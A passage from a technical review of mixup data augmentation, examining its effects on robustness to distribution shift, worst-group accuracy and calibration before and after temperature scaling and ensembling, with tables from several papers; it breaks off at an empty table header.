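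On corrupted CIFAR-100, the wide network's calibration error before temperature scaling was 17.4% with ordinary training, 16.5% with mixup and 10.5% with RegMixup. After scaling, the errors were 9.9%, 10.5% and 7.9%, respectively. Much of plain mixup's benefit under shift is thus a general reduction in confidence, which temperature scaling can also provide by fitting a single number.

### Groups that are rare in training

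A model can also fail because it relies on a shortcut. In Waterbirds, an artificial dataset, most landbirds in the training set appear against land and most waterbirds against water. A model can score well by using the background but then misclassify a waterbird in a forest. Each combination of bird and background counts as a group, and researchers compare methods by worst-group accuracy.

Plain mixup has no obvious way to break such a shortcut, since a random pair usually consists of two typical examples. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, proposed mixing only selected pairs. Their method, LISA, uses two rules:

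- Mix examples of the same class from different domains, such as a landbird on land and a landbird on water. The blend then shows both backgrounds under one label.
- Mix examples of different classes from the same domain, such as a landbird and a waterbird that are both on water. The background then says nothing about which label should get more weight.

A setting controls how often each rule applies. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent on four datasets. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits whose color is misleading, CelebA contains celebrity photographs in which hair color and gender are linked, and CivilComments contains online comments that mention different groups of people. Upweighting is a standard remedy that makes examples from small groups count more, without any mixing.

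| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 63.7 | 47.8 | 56.0 |
| Mixing random pairs | 3.1 | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Upweighting | 66.0 | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Random pairs and upweighting | 71.8 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
| LISA | 73.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

Mixing random pairs lowered the worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, barely changed it on the digits and raised it by 11 points on CivilComments. It also didn't reliably stop the networks from using the domain. Yao and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the domain from a network's logits. On three of four datasets, the classifier was more accurate with the mixup network's logits than with the ordinary network's. On the digits, its accuracy was 92% compared with 83%.

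LISA did far better than ordinary training, but upweighting alone achieved 80% to 95% of LISA's gain on each dataset, so it is unclear how much the mixing contributes.

### Mixing or resampling?

Choosing which images to pair also changes how often the network sees each class. In Waterbirds, 77% of the training images show landbirds. Suppose each image is paired with one from the other class. In 100 pairs, the first images are 77 landbirds and 23 waterbirds, so their partners are 77 waterbirds and 23 landbirds. The pairing therefore balances the classes at 100 images each, before any images are mixed.

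In *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) argued that this resampling explains much of what selective mixup achieves. They also proved that, with more than two classes, mixing different classes makes the class frequencies more even, assuming that every other class is equally likely to supply the partner. Drawing partners straight from the data instead favors common classes. With classes at 80%, 10% and 10%, the largest class falls to 45% under that assumption and to 49% without it, so the frequencies still become more even in this example.

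As their main control, the researchers selected pairs exactly as selective mixup does but left the images unmixed. They put both members of each pair into the training batch, then dropped half of the batch at random to keep its size the same. Any difference from ordinary training must then come from resampling. They ran every method nine times on five datasets where selective mixup had already shown gains.

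| Dataset | Task | Where selective mixup's gain came from |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell two types of bird apart | Resampling |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Resampling, and mixing made the best rule worse |
| Yearbook | Classify portraits by gender across decades | Partly mixing within a class, partly resampling |
| arXiv | Assign paper titles to 172 subject categories | Both, roughly added together |
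| MIMIC-Readmission | Predict return to hospital within 15 days | Both, roughly added together |

On Waterbirds and CivilComments, no version of selective mixup did better than sampling every combination of class and domain equally often. Plain mixup did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds and slightly worse on Yearbook, but better on the datasets of paper titles and hospital records.

Results on the Yearbook dataset are the clearest evidence that mixing itself helps. Mixing images of the same class leaves the class frequencies unchanged, yet it performed significantly better than ordinary training. Combining it with balanced classes gave the best result on that dataset.

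If selective mixup helps because of resampling, it should fail when the test data are less balanced than the training data. Teney and colleagues checked this on Yearbook by training on portraits from 1970 to 2010 and testing on those from 1930 to 1970, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The methods that had helped before made results worse. Benchmarks that use worst-group accuracy don't reveal this risk because they weight all groups equally, which favors any method that balances the training data.

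The evidence for resampling is strong on these five datasets but doesn't settle the question for others. The main Waterbirds and CivilComments experiments trained only a linear classifier on fixed features, though limited tests with fully trained networks gave similar results. Yao and colleagues found that LISA scored 6 to 7 points higher than upweighting on CelebA and the colored digits, two datasets the later study didn't include. They had no control with selected but unmixed pairs, so we don't know how much of that lead came from mixing.

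### Domains that are absent from training

Resampling the training data can't supply examples from a hospital or a scanner that the data don't cover. Yao and colleagues tested this harder case on five datasets, with accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Tested on | Ordinary | Random pairs | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tissue slides | A new hospital | 70.3 | 71.2 | 77.1 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Worst region, later years | 32.8 | 34.2 | 35.5 |
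| RxRx1, cell images | New laboratory batches | 29.9 | 26.5 | 31.9 |
| Amazon, product reviews | New reviewers, 10th percentile | 53.8 | 53.3 | 54.7 |
| MetaShift, photographs | New backgrounds | 52.1 | 51.3 | 54.2 |

Mixing random pairs helped on two datasets and hurt on three. The gain on Camelyon17 means little, because results there varied by 5 to 6 points between runs.

LISA used only same-class pairs on all five, so the labels stayed hard. Because it also ignored the domains on the first three, it didn't change how often the networks saw each class. Its gains on satellite and cell images therefore can't come from balancing classes, and they agree with the Yearbook result that mixing within a class can help. Some of these experiments used CutMix or mixed hidden features instead of blending the inputs. Either way, varying the inputs without changing the labels helped, which the account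 of mixup based on gradual change between classes doesn't explain.

A medical study from July 2026, *Enhancing Prostate Cancer Segmentation for Multi-Domain Generalization*, is more favorable to plain mixup. Simeth, Madhavan and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to outline tumors on prostate scans from one type of scanner and tested them on five sets of scans from other machines. They scored each outline on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference and 50 is the level of agreement between two radiologists.

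Plain mixup raised the median score across all test sets from 25.9 to 40.4 for one network and from 30.6 to 36.6 for the other. On individual test sets, it improved nine of the ten scores and left one unchanged. The largest gains were on one collection that supplied about half of the test lesions. On scans taken during radiation treatment, the scores hardly changed, and with mixup one network found 69% of the tumors, compared with 78% without it.

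Simeth and colleagues also tested their own method, which mixes hidden features at several layers. It scored 38.6 and 39.4, so it beat plain mixup on only one of the two networks. The training set contained just 191 tumors, so mixup may have helped simply by reducing overfitting. All five test sets come from other scanners, so the scores can't show how much of the gain is specific to the change of scanner.

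## Does mixup bring confidence closer to accuracy?

Mixup usually lowers a network's confidence. This improves calibration when the reduction is about as large as the network's overconfidence without mixup, as it often is with light mixing. Heavier mixing, including the common setting α = 1, can make an accurate image classifier so underconfident that its calibration error is larger than without mixup. Valdenegro-Toro's 2026 notes still state without conditions that mixup improves calibration.

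These findings are for networks whose confidence was not corrected after training. Correcting it changes how networks trained with and without mixup compare, and *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* found that mixup usually makes such corrections less effective.

### The 2019 experiments

Thulasidasan and colleagues trained networks with and without mixup on STL-10, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet. They also trained a small text classifier on two datasets of film reviews and one of questions, mixing word embeddings instead of raw text. On the smaller image datasets, networks trained with mixup generally had the lowest calibration error, ahead of those trained with label smoothing or a penalty on confident predictions. On ImageNet, mixup did better than label smoothing when the network was a ResNeXt-101 but not when it was a ResNet-50. Mixup also improved calibration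 on all three text datasets.

They also tracked a VGG-16's accuracy and confidence as it trained on CIFAR-100. With ordinary training, the network was underconfident at first. Its accuracy then leveled off while its confidence kept rising, and by the end it was clearly overconfident. With mixup, accuracy and confidence stayed much closer together.

The exact figures for a ResNet-18 show how much depends on α:

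| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 0.023 | 78.3% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2% | 0.019 | 79.6% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.0% | 0.100 | 79.5% | 0.091 |
| Label smoothing, 0.1 | 95.5% | 0.089 | 79.1% | 0.066 |

With the lower α, mixup reduced the ECE on CIFAR-10 by only 0.004. The gain on CIFAR-100 is uncertain. Another table in the same paper lists an ECE of 0.047 for what appears to be the same network, since the accuracy is also 79.57%, and that would be almost no improvement on 0.049.

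At α = 1, the value the original mixup paper used on these datasets, the ECE was four times as high as with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and nearly twice as high on CIFAR-100. At least 0.06 of the CIFAR-10 ECE must come from underconfidence, because a network that gets 96% of images right can be overconfident by at most 0.04 on average.

Of the values tested, α between 0.2 and 0.4 gave the best calibration. Higher values made models underconfident. The measure that counts only overconfidence does not capture this, and it kept improving as α grew. Thulasidasan and colleagues linked the underconfidence to manifold intrusion, where a blended image falls close to a third class, but this rarely happens with CIFAR images. Softer labels, which they also mention, are the more likely cause.

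Later work confirms the pattern. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) found that confidence drops rapidly as α increases, and *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking* (2025) describes mixup's calibration as highly sensitive to α.

Manifold mixup was less reliably calibrated than plain mixup in the 2019 tests. After the usual 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, its ECE was 0.22 with an 18-layer network and 0.19 with a 34-layer one, compared with 0.05 and 0.03 for plain mixup. Training ten times longer lowered manifold mixup's ECE to 0.06 and 0.03.

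ECE did not rise over 1,000 epochs of plain mixup training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the decline in accuracy that Liu, Wang and colleagues found in long mixup runs, because ECE can stay flat while accuracy and confidence fall together.

### Mixing the images but not the labels

Thulasidasan and colleagues tested whether mixing images without mixing their labels improves calibration. They gave each mixed image the hard label of the image with the larger weight in the mixture. Across several datasets and networks, this did not give the calibration benefit of full mixup, so the benefit does not come from more varied training images alone.

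They concluded that hard labels contribute to overconfidence. A more exact conclusion would be that the labels have to reflect how ambiguous the blend is. Hard labels drawn at random in the blend's proportions would give the same average loss as mixup's soft labels. But the control always labels a 60/40 blend of cat and dog "cat", which trains the network to be certain about an ambiguous picture.

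Soft labels alone are not enough either. In the table, label smoothing made calibration worse than ordinary training on both datasets.

### From softer labels to lower confidence

Suppose a network learned to output exactly the mixed label for every blend. At α = 1, the larger label weight averages 0.75 for pairs from different classes. With ten equally common classes, one pair in ten shares a class and keeps a hard label, so the overall average is

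$$0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.775.$$

The network's average confidence on blends would then be 77.5%, whereas hard labels push it toward 100%. At α = 0.4, the same calculation gives about 86%.

Users need confidence that matches accuracy on unmixed images, and the mixed labels don't determine it. An unmixed image has a mixing weight of exactly 1, so a network whose confidence equaled the mixing weight up to 1 would be 100% confident on it. Chidambaram and colleagues' theorem leads to the same result for training images, provided the network is flexible enough and no blend of other examples produces the same image.

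Real networks are less flexible. Their output changes gradually, so low confidence on blends carries over to whole images that resemble them. The size of this effect depends on the network, the data and α. In the logistic regression with four points, for example, the exact mixup solution still had 97% confidence on the training examples.

The 77.5% figure also does not depend on how difficult the task is, so it is the same for a network that gets 96% of test images right as for one that gets 60% right. The mixup loss does not compare confidence with accuracy on new images, so the two will match only if α happens to suit the problem or someone tunes it.

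### When the theory predicts an improvement

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, worked out a case where the right amount of shrinkage can be calculated. There are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The inputs have $p$ features, and each class forms a round Gaussian cloud, one centered at $\theta$ and the other at $-\theta$. With the variance set to 1, the classifier estimates the center from $n$ examples and computes its confidence in class 1 from the estimate:

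$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i, \qquad \hat p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\hat\theta^{\top}x}}$$

If the estimate were exact, these confidences would be perfectly calibrated. But every feature adds some estimation error. The errors make $\hat\theta$ longer without pointing it any better toward the true center, and a longer $\hat\theta$ means more extreme scores. Among inputs with the same score $v = \hat\theta^{\top}x$, the true frequency of class 1 is

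$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2cv}}, \qquad c = \frac{\hat\theta^{\top}\theta}{\lVert\hat\theta\rVert^2} \approx \frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + p/n}.$$

The classifier behaves as if $c$ were 1. In high dimensions, where $p$ is comparable to $n$, $c$ is clearly below 1 and the classifier is overconfident. With few features and many examples, $c$ is close to 1 and there is little overconfidence to correct.

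Applying the same estimate to blended inputs and labels shortens $\hat\theta$. For balanced classes, mixup multiplies it by about

$$\frac{\alpha+1}{2\alpha+1},$$

which is 0.86 for α = 0.2 and two thirds for α = 1, and never falls below one half. This factor depends only on α, whereas the correction that the classifier needs depends on $p/n$ and on the distance between the classes. The next table shows the consequences for 1,000 training examples, a center at distance 1 from the origin and an input whose ordinary score is 1.

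| Features | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, mixup with α = 1 | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2,000 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

With 500 features, α = 1 happens to make confidence match accuracy exactly. With 2,000, it reduces overconfidence but doesn't remove it, and with 100 it replaces a small overconfidence with a larger underconfidence. The decisions are the same in both columns because shortening $\hat\theta$ doesn't change the sign of the score. In this model, mixup amounts to temperature scaling with a temperature that α fixes in advance.

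Zhang and colleagues proved that if $p/n$ lies within a certain range and the classes are not too far apart, mixup lowers ECE with high probability for some setting of the Beta distribution. For any fixed setting, however, mixup raises ECE once $p/n$ is small enough. They also proved that for sufficiently separated classes, the first small amount of mixing lowers ECE more steeply when $p/n$ is larger. The result that mixup can lower ECE extends to data that become Gaussian after a transformation, provided the classifier can learn to undo the transformation closely enough.

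The theorem shows only that a suitable setting exists, so it doesn't guarantee that α = 1 or any other default is suitable. It also covers a classifier that averages its examples, not a deep network that minimizes cross-entropy over ten classes. And it doesn't apply to problems with few features and plenty of data, such as the example from *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* in which a perfectly calibrated model with a single input becomes miscalibrated with mixup.

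In experiments with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ECE changed in the predicted direction. At α = 1, mixup reduced it for wide or deep networks and could increase it for small ones. But the number of weights is only a loose substitute for $p$. Even the narrowest network, with ten units per layer, had about 31,000 weights for 50,000 training images, a ratio of about 0.6, which is not close to zero.

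### Data that the model labels itself

Because labels are expensive, people often train a classifier on a few labeled examples, use it to assign "pseudo-labels" to many unlabeled ones, and retrain it on both sets. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in the Gaussian model, pseudo-labels can improve calibration when real labels are scarce but worsen it when real labels are plentiful.

The harm arises because the classifier assigns each input to the class on whose side it falls, so no pseudo-labeled input appears to be on the wrong side, and the classes look farther apart than they are. Suppose the true center is again at distance 1, and there are many labeled examples but far more unlabeled ones. Retraining then puts the estimated center about 17% too far away, which makes the classifier overconfident. Mixup with α = 0.2 reduces the estimated distance by 14%, which brings it back to almost exactly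 1.

Under Zhang and colleagues' more general theorem, some amount of mixing during retraining lowers the ECE if class separation is bounded and there is enough data. In four tests with ResNets, pseudo-labels alone improved calibration twice and worsened it twice, and adding mixup at the last step improved it every time.

Two methods build on this idea. *ADAPT* (2025) uses mixup in malware detection, where only predictions above a confidence threshold become pseudo-labels. Lowering confidence reduces the number of predictions that pass a fixed threshold, but it makes the accepted labels more accurate only if confidence tends to be higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones. *CalibrateMix* (2025) guides the choice of which examples to mix instead of pairing them at random. It reports clearly better calibration than the methods it extends, and slightly lower error in most settings.

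### What mixup does inside the network

A geometric explanation starts from how networks arrange classes in their last layer. Late in ordinary training, the features of all training images from one class tend to gather at a single point, and the points for different classes spread out at equal distances and angles, a pattern called neural collapse. With three classes, the points form an equilateral triangle.

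In *Pushing Boundaries*, Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) examined how mixup changes the arrangement. Blends of two images from the same class still gathered at the corners. Blends of different classes formed channels between the corners, with equal blends near the middle. In networks trained without mixup, the same blends were scattered in the space between classes.

They argue that calibration improves because confidence and accuracy fall together toward the middle of a channel. Near a corner, confidence is high and a small disturbance to the features rarely changes the predicted class, while near the middle, confidence is low and a small disturbance can easily push the features across the decision boundary. If test images behave like slightly disturbed training blends, the network will tend to be less confident on the images it misclassifies.

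This gives a plausible reason for the direction of the effect, but it doesn't determine how much confidence should fall. The paper's own ECE results on CIFAR-10 show the difference:

| Network | Ordinary | Mixup, α = 0.4 | Mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-40-10 | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.077 |
| ViT-B/4, a vision transformer | 0.122 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

The WideResNet formed channels at α = 1, yet its ECE more than tripled. Its accuracy was 97.3%, so most of the calibration error must be underconfidence. Forming channels is therefore not enough for good calibration. The result also shows that large networks don't always benefit from strong mixing, although the experiments with fully connected networks might suggest that they do.

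The vision transformer started out far more overconfident, and its calibration improved greatly at both settings. Part of the improvement came from better predictions, because mixup with α = 1 raised its accuracy from 86.9% to 92.6%. If the model trained without mixup was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 99%. Higher accuracy would then account for about half of the fall in ECE, and lower confidence for the rest.

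Fisher and colleagues also derived the best possible features for a simplified network that can assign any features to each blend, subject to a small penalty on their size. In this model, the features of same-class blends do not depend on the mixing weight. With the settings they used to plot the solution, the formula gives a confidence above 99.999% on unmixed training images. This again suggests that real mixup networks are less confident on unmixed images because their flexibility is limited, not because the mixed labels require it.

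### Transformers on text

In *MixUp Training Leads to Reduced Overfitting and Improved Calibration*, Zhang and Vaidya (2021) trained BERT on five tasks: judging film reviews (IMDb), sorting news by topic (AG News), recognizing grammatical sentences (CoLA), deciding whether one statement follows from another (RTE) and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). They mixed finished sentence embeddings, individual token embeddings, or the features at a randomly chosen layer. The table gives the ECE, averaged over five runs.

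| Task | Ordinary | Sentences mixed | Tokens mixed | Random layer mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, 25,000 examples | 0.077 | 0.058 | 0.068 | 0.044 |
| IMDb, 32 examples | 0.290 | 0.210 | 0.089 | 0.034 |
| AG News, 120,000 examples | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| AG News, 32 examples | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.048 |
| CoLA | 0.115 | 0.097 | 0.101 | 0.090 |
| RTE | 0.276 | 0.208 | not tested | not tested |
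| BoolQ | 0.248 | 0.218 | not tested | not tested |

Every form of mixing lowered the average ECE on every task, although some differences on the full AG News dataset were no larger than the uncertainty between runs. Zhang and Vaidya used α = 1 for four of the tasks and 0.75 for CoLA. These settings did not harm calibration as they can on CIFAR-10, probably because BERT was so overconfident without mixup. On RTE, accuracy was 63.8% with and without mixup. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence fell from about 91% to 85%, still far above its accuracy.

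The largest gains came with only 32 training examples, which fits the Gaussian theory, where scarce data cause the most overconfidence. The IMDb model trained on 32 reviews with mixing at a random layer had a lower ECE than the one trained on 25,000 reviews without mixup. But it was right only 72% of the time, compared with 92% for the other model.

Mixup consistently improved calibration on text, even though the sentences that *inversedMixup* decoded from blended embeddings often didn't fit their labels. This may be because calibration improves mainly when an overconfident model becomes less confident, and even inaccurate soft labels can lower its confidence.

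### Distillation

In distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the output of a larger, trained teacher network. The June 2026 experiments in *Beyond Dark Knowledge* fed blended images to both. The teacher had never trained on blended images, and on CIFAR-100 the student learned only from the teacher's output, without any mixed labels. The clearest test compares this with distillation on unmixed images, using the same teacher and softening its output by the same amount. Each cell gives the result without mixup, then with it.

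| Teacher | Student accuracy | Student confidence | Student ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Large | 82.8% → 86.3% | 86.4% → 87.5% | 0.040 → 0.020 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.8% → 85.8% | 87.4% → 88.8% | 0.048 → 0.032 |
| ResNet152V2 | 82.0% → 84.1% | 88.0% → 88.9% | 0.061 → 0.050 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 79.6% → 81.1% | 76.6% → 77.5% | 0.031 → 0.036 |

Mixup improved calibration for three of the four teachers. Confidence rose slightly in every case, but accuracy rose more. This narrowed the gap between them for the three overconfident students and widened it for the fourth, which was already underconfident. The paper's statement that mixup gave a lower ECE at every temperature is therefore wrong for ConvNeXt-Tiny.

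The paper also reports that distillation with mixup cuts overconfidence by a factor of ten compared with an ordinary student. Some of the figures behind this claim can't be right. On ImageNet, the ordinary student has an average confidence of 86.0% and an accuracy of 70.1%. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between the two, 0.159, but the paper reports 0.127. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary student's ECE of 0.107 is too high for its accuracy of 96.4% and confidence of 98.6%. The CIFAR-100 student trained with mixup and no teacher also has an impossible ECE, so these experiments provide no usable test of mixup alone.

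### Large language models

There is little evidence on large language models. The closest is *MergeMix* (2025), which presents a mixup variant for vision transformers and for language models that also accept images. In the paper's CIFAR-100 tests, the variant had the lowest ECE among mixup methods designed for vision transformers, at 0.067 with a small network and 0.097 with a larger one. For the language models, the researchers measured calibration on four sets of short-answer questions about images and found that their training could reduce ECE. That training combines mixed images with a loss that ranks preferred answers above others. The researchers credit the ranking signal for part of the improvement, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

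## Does the calibration gain survive temperature scaling and ensembling?

In most tests, mixup's calibration gain survives neither temperature scaling nor ensembling. After temperature scaling, networks trained with mixup usually have a slightly higher calibration error than ordinarily trained ones, and averaging several mixup networks makes their underconfidence worse. Light mixing still helps people who have no data to correct a network's confidence.

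If mixup improves calibration mainly by lowering confidence, a temperature fitted after training should improve it more. The user chooses α before training, without knowing how overconfident the network will be, but fits the temperature to the network's actual errors on held-out data. If a network is barely overconfident, lowering its confidence makes calibration worse.

### Networks with little overconfidence to remove

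Maroñas, Ramos and Paredes (2020), in *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks*, tested several families of deep image networks on five datasets. For two of these, which contain photographs of bird species and car models, they used networks already trained on ImageNet. The table gives averages over all networks, in percent. The last column shows results with an added loss that they designed to correct Mixup's harm to calibration.

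| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, mixup | ECE, ordinary | ECE, mixup | ECE, mixup and new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 96.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 11.6 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| SVHN | 96.3 | 96.4 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Birds | 78.5 | 79.6 | 2.4 | 14.2 | 5.0 |
| Cars | 86.7 | 86.7 | 2.1 | 18.1 | 2.8 |

Mixup improved calibration only on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary networks were badly calibrated. It harmed calibration most on birds and cars, where the ordinary networks had an ECE of about 2%. The mixup networks misclassified 13.3% of the car images, so overconfidence can explain at most 13.3 points of their 18.1% ECE, and at least 4.8 points must come from underconfidence.

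Thulasidasan and colleagues had reported a general improvement a year earlier. Maroñas and colleagues suggest that their results differ because their networks were deeper. That explanation is doubtful, since deeper networks tend to be more overconfident, which would give mixup more to correct. The choice of α more likely explains the difference. Maroñas and colleagues used the settings from the original mixup paper, with α = 1 on CIFAR-10, and the 2019 experiments also found a higher ECE at that value.

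The new loss adds a penalty for any mismatch between confidence and accuracy within a training batch. In its simplest form, the total is

$$L = \text{cross-entropy} + \beta\,(\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy})^2,$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A batch with 95% accuracy and 80% average confidence has a penalty of 0.15² = 0.0225 times β, and training reduces it by raising confidence. The cross-entropy uses the blends, while the penalty worked best on the unmixed images for most datasets.

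With ordinary training, the penalty changed little, because a network that classifies nearly every training image correctly can satisfy it by making nearly certain predictions. With mixup, the penalty undid most of the harm to calibration, probably because pushing predictions toward certainty offsets the effect of the soft labels. On SVHN, birds and cars, however, the ECE was still higher than with ordinary training and no penalty.

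### Before and after temperature scaling

In *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared mixup with ordinary training before and after temperature scaling. They trained ResNets with 18, 50, 110 and 152 layers on four datasets, three times each. For each network, they chose the temperature that gave the best calibration on held-out images (10,000 for Tiny ImageNet and 5,000 for most datasets). The table shows the ECE in percent before and after scaling, averaged over the four networks.

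| Dataset | Ordinary | Mixup, α = 0.1 | Mixup, α = 0.5 | Mixup, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.5 → 0.76 | 2.4 → 1.04 | 9.5 → 1.23 | 13.8 → 1.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.6 → 0.73 | 2.5 → 1.08 | 6.5 → 1.08 | 11.3 → 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.8 → 2.51 | 5.2 → 1.67 | 5.6 → 2.41 | 8.9 → 2.61 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 21.5 → 1.31 | 9.1 → 1.56 | 3.3 → 1.53 | 6.3 → 1.85 |

Mixup's calibration gain rarely survives temperature scaling. Before scaling, mixup had the lower ECE in 29 of the 48 comparisons between individual networks. After scaling, its ECE was lower in seven, tied in two and higher in 39. Six of those seven were on CIFAR-100, where all four networks trained with α = 0.1 kept a lower ECE than ordinary training gave.

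A badly chosen temperature doesn't explain the result. Wang and colleagues also fitted the temperature directly on the test images, which shows roughly the best calibration any temperature could achieve, and mixup still did worse in most cases. Mixup also usually did worse after histogram binning, which replaces a network's confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence on held-out data. Its ECE was higher than that of ordinary training in 15 of the 18 comparisons in the paper's appendix.

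The loss is small, though. On CIFAR-10, mixup with α = 1 raises ECE after scaling by 0.13 points but also raises accuracy by 1.5 points, a tradeoff many users would accept. The table shows more clearly that temperature scaling removes nearly all of mixup's calibration advantage. On Tiny ImageNet with α = 0.5, mixup lowers ECE by 18 points before scaling but raises it by 0.2 points after.

### Why a mixup network can be harder to correct

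A single temperature can make all predictions more or less confident, but it can't restore a difference between easy and hard images that the network has lost. Suppose half the images in a two-class problem are easy and half are hard, and two networks each get 99% of the easy images and 80% of the hard ones right.

| Network | Confidence, easy images | Confidence, hard images | ECE | Lowest ECE with one temperature |
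|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.99% | 94.1% | 7.6% | 0% |
| B | 90% | 80% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Network A is overconfident on both easy and hard images because its logits are exactly twice as large as they should be, so a temperature of 2 corrects both groups. Network B has the lower ECE before scaling, but no single temperature can correct it, because its confidence should rise on the easy images and stay the same on the hard ones.

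Wang and colleagues argue that mixup's soft labels have this kind of effect because they hold confidence down during training and leave less room for later correction. To test this, they applied label mixing and image mixing separately. Label mixing alone raised the ECE after scaling on all four datasets, by 0.55 to 1.56 points on average. Image mixing alone, with hard labels, lowered it by 0.16 to 0.53 points on three datasets and raised it by 0.27 on Tiny ImageNet. But image mixing alone lost most of mixup's accuracy gain. On CIFAR-100, it improved accuracy by 0.18 points over ordinary training, compared with 3.55 for full mixup at α = 1.

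These results suggest that soft labels harm calibration, but less in actual mixup than when only the labels are mixed. On CIFAR-100, label mixing alone added 1.56 points of ECE and full mixup only 0.10, so blending the images too prevents most of the harm. The experiments also don't measure whether mixup brings the confidence on easy and hard images closer together, as in network B.

### Recovering two predictions from two blends

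Their remedy keeps the blended images and gets rid of the soft labels. It blends the same two images, $a$ and $b$, twice. The first blend contains a share $\lambda_1$ of image $a$, drawn between 0.5 and 1, and the second a share $\lambda_2$, drawn between 0 and 0.5. If the network's logits change linearly between the images, its outputs on the blends are

$$z_1 = \lambda_1 z_a + (1-\lambda_1)z_b, \qquad z_2 = \lambda_2 z_a + (1-\lambda_2)z_b.$$

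These are two equations with two unknowns, so one can solve for the logits of the unmixed images:

$$z_a = \frac{(1-\lambda_2)z_1 - (1-\lambda_1)z_2}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}, \qquad z_b = \frac{\lambda_1 z_2 - \lambda_2 z_1}{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}$$

(The published formula for $z_b$ swaps the two outputs.) Suppose image $a$'s share is 0.8 in the first blend and 0.3 in the second, and the "cat" logits for these blends are 2.8 and −0.2. The recovered logits are 4 for image $a$ and −2 for image $b$. Training applies the ordinary loss to each recovered prediction with its own hard label, so the loss does not favor uncertain predictions.

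Real networks aren't exactly linear, and dividing by $\lambda_1-\lambda_2$ magnifies the error when the two shares are close, so one version keeps the shares more than 0.5 apart. The method, mixup inference in training (MIT), either recovers the logits only at the end of the network or also separates and remixes the features after each block of layers. The version that also remixed features and kept the shares apart had a lower ECE after temperature scaling than ordinary training on all four datasets, by 0.04 to 0.53 points on average. It was also 0.4 to 3.4 points more accurate.

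The same recovery step can run at test time on a network already trained with mixup. With 15 rounds per image, it lowered the scaled ECE of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 from 0.83% to 0.46%. An ordinary ensemble with the same computing budget did about as well.

However, MIT depends on held-out data. According to the appendix, its confidences are badly calibrated before temperature scaling because the method removes the part of mixup that lowers them.

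### Why averaging makes underconfidence worse

An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks. Its confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members. If member $j$ of $J$ gives class $k$ the probability $p_{jk}$, then

$$\max_k \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} p_{jk} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j} \max_k p_{jk},$$

with equality only when the members can agree on a top class. Accuracy usually rises, because the members outvote one another's mistakes. An ensemble is therefore less confident than its members at the same time as it is right more often. That helps when the members are overconfident and hurts when they are already underconfident.

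Suppose three networks sort the same 100 images into two classes. All three are right on 84 images and all three are wrong on 4. They split two to one on the other 12, and the majority is right on 9 of those. The networks' average accuracy is then 91%, and the ensemble's is 93%. Suppose also that ordinary networks always report 95% confidence, and that mixup networks make the same predictions with 85% confidence.

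| | Accuracy | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 95% (4 points too high) | 85% (6 points too low) |
| Ensemble of three | 93% | 91.4% (1.6 points too low) | 82.2% (10.8 points too low) |

Averaging shrinks the ordinary networks' error and nearly doubles that of the mixup networks.

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, found this pattern with three kinds of ensemble. They used wide residual networks on CIFAR and mixup with α = 1, which gave the best results in their search. The table shows the ECE in percent for two of the kinds, ensembles of four networks that share most of their weights and ensembles of four independently trained networks. The last column shows their remedy, CAMixup.

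| Test | Ordinary ensemble | Mixup ensemble | CAMixup ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
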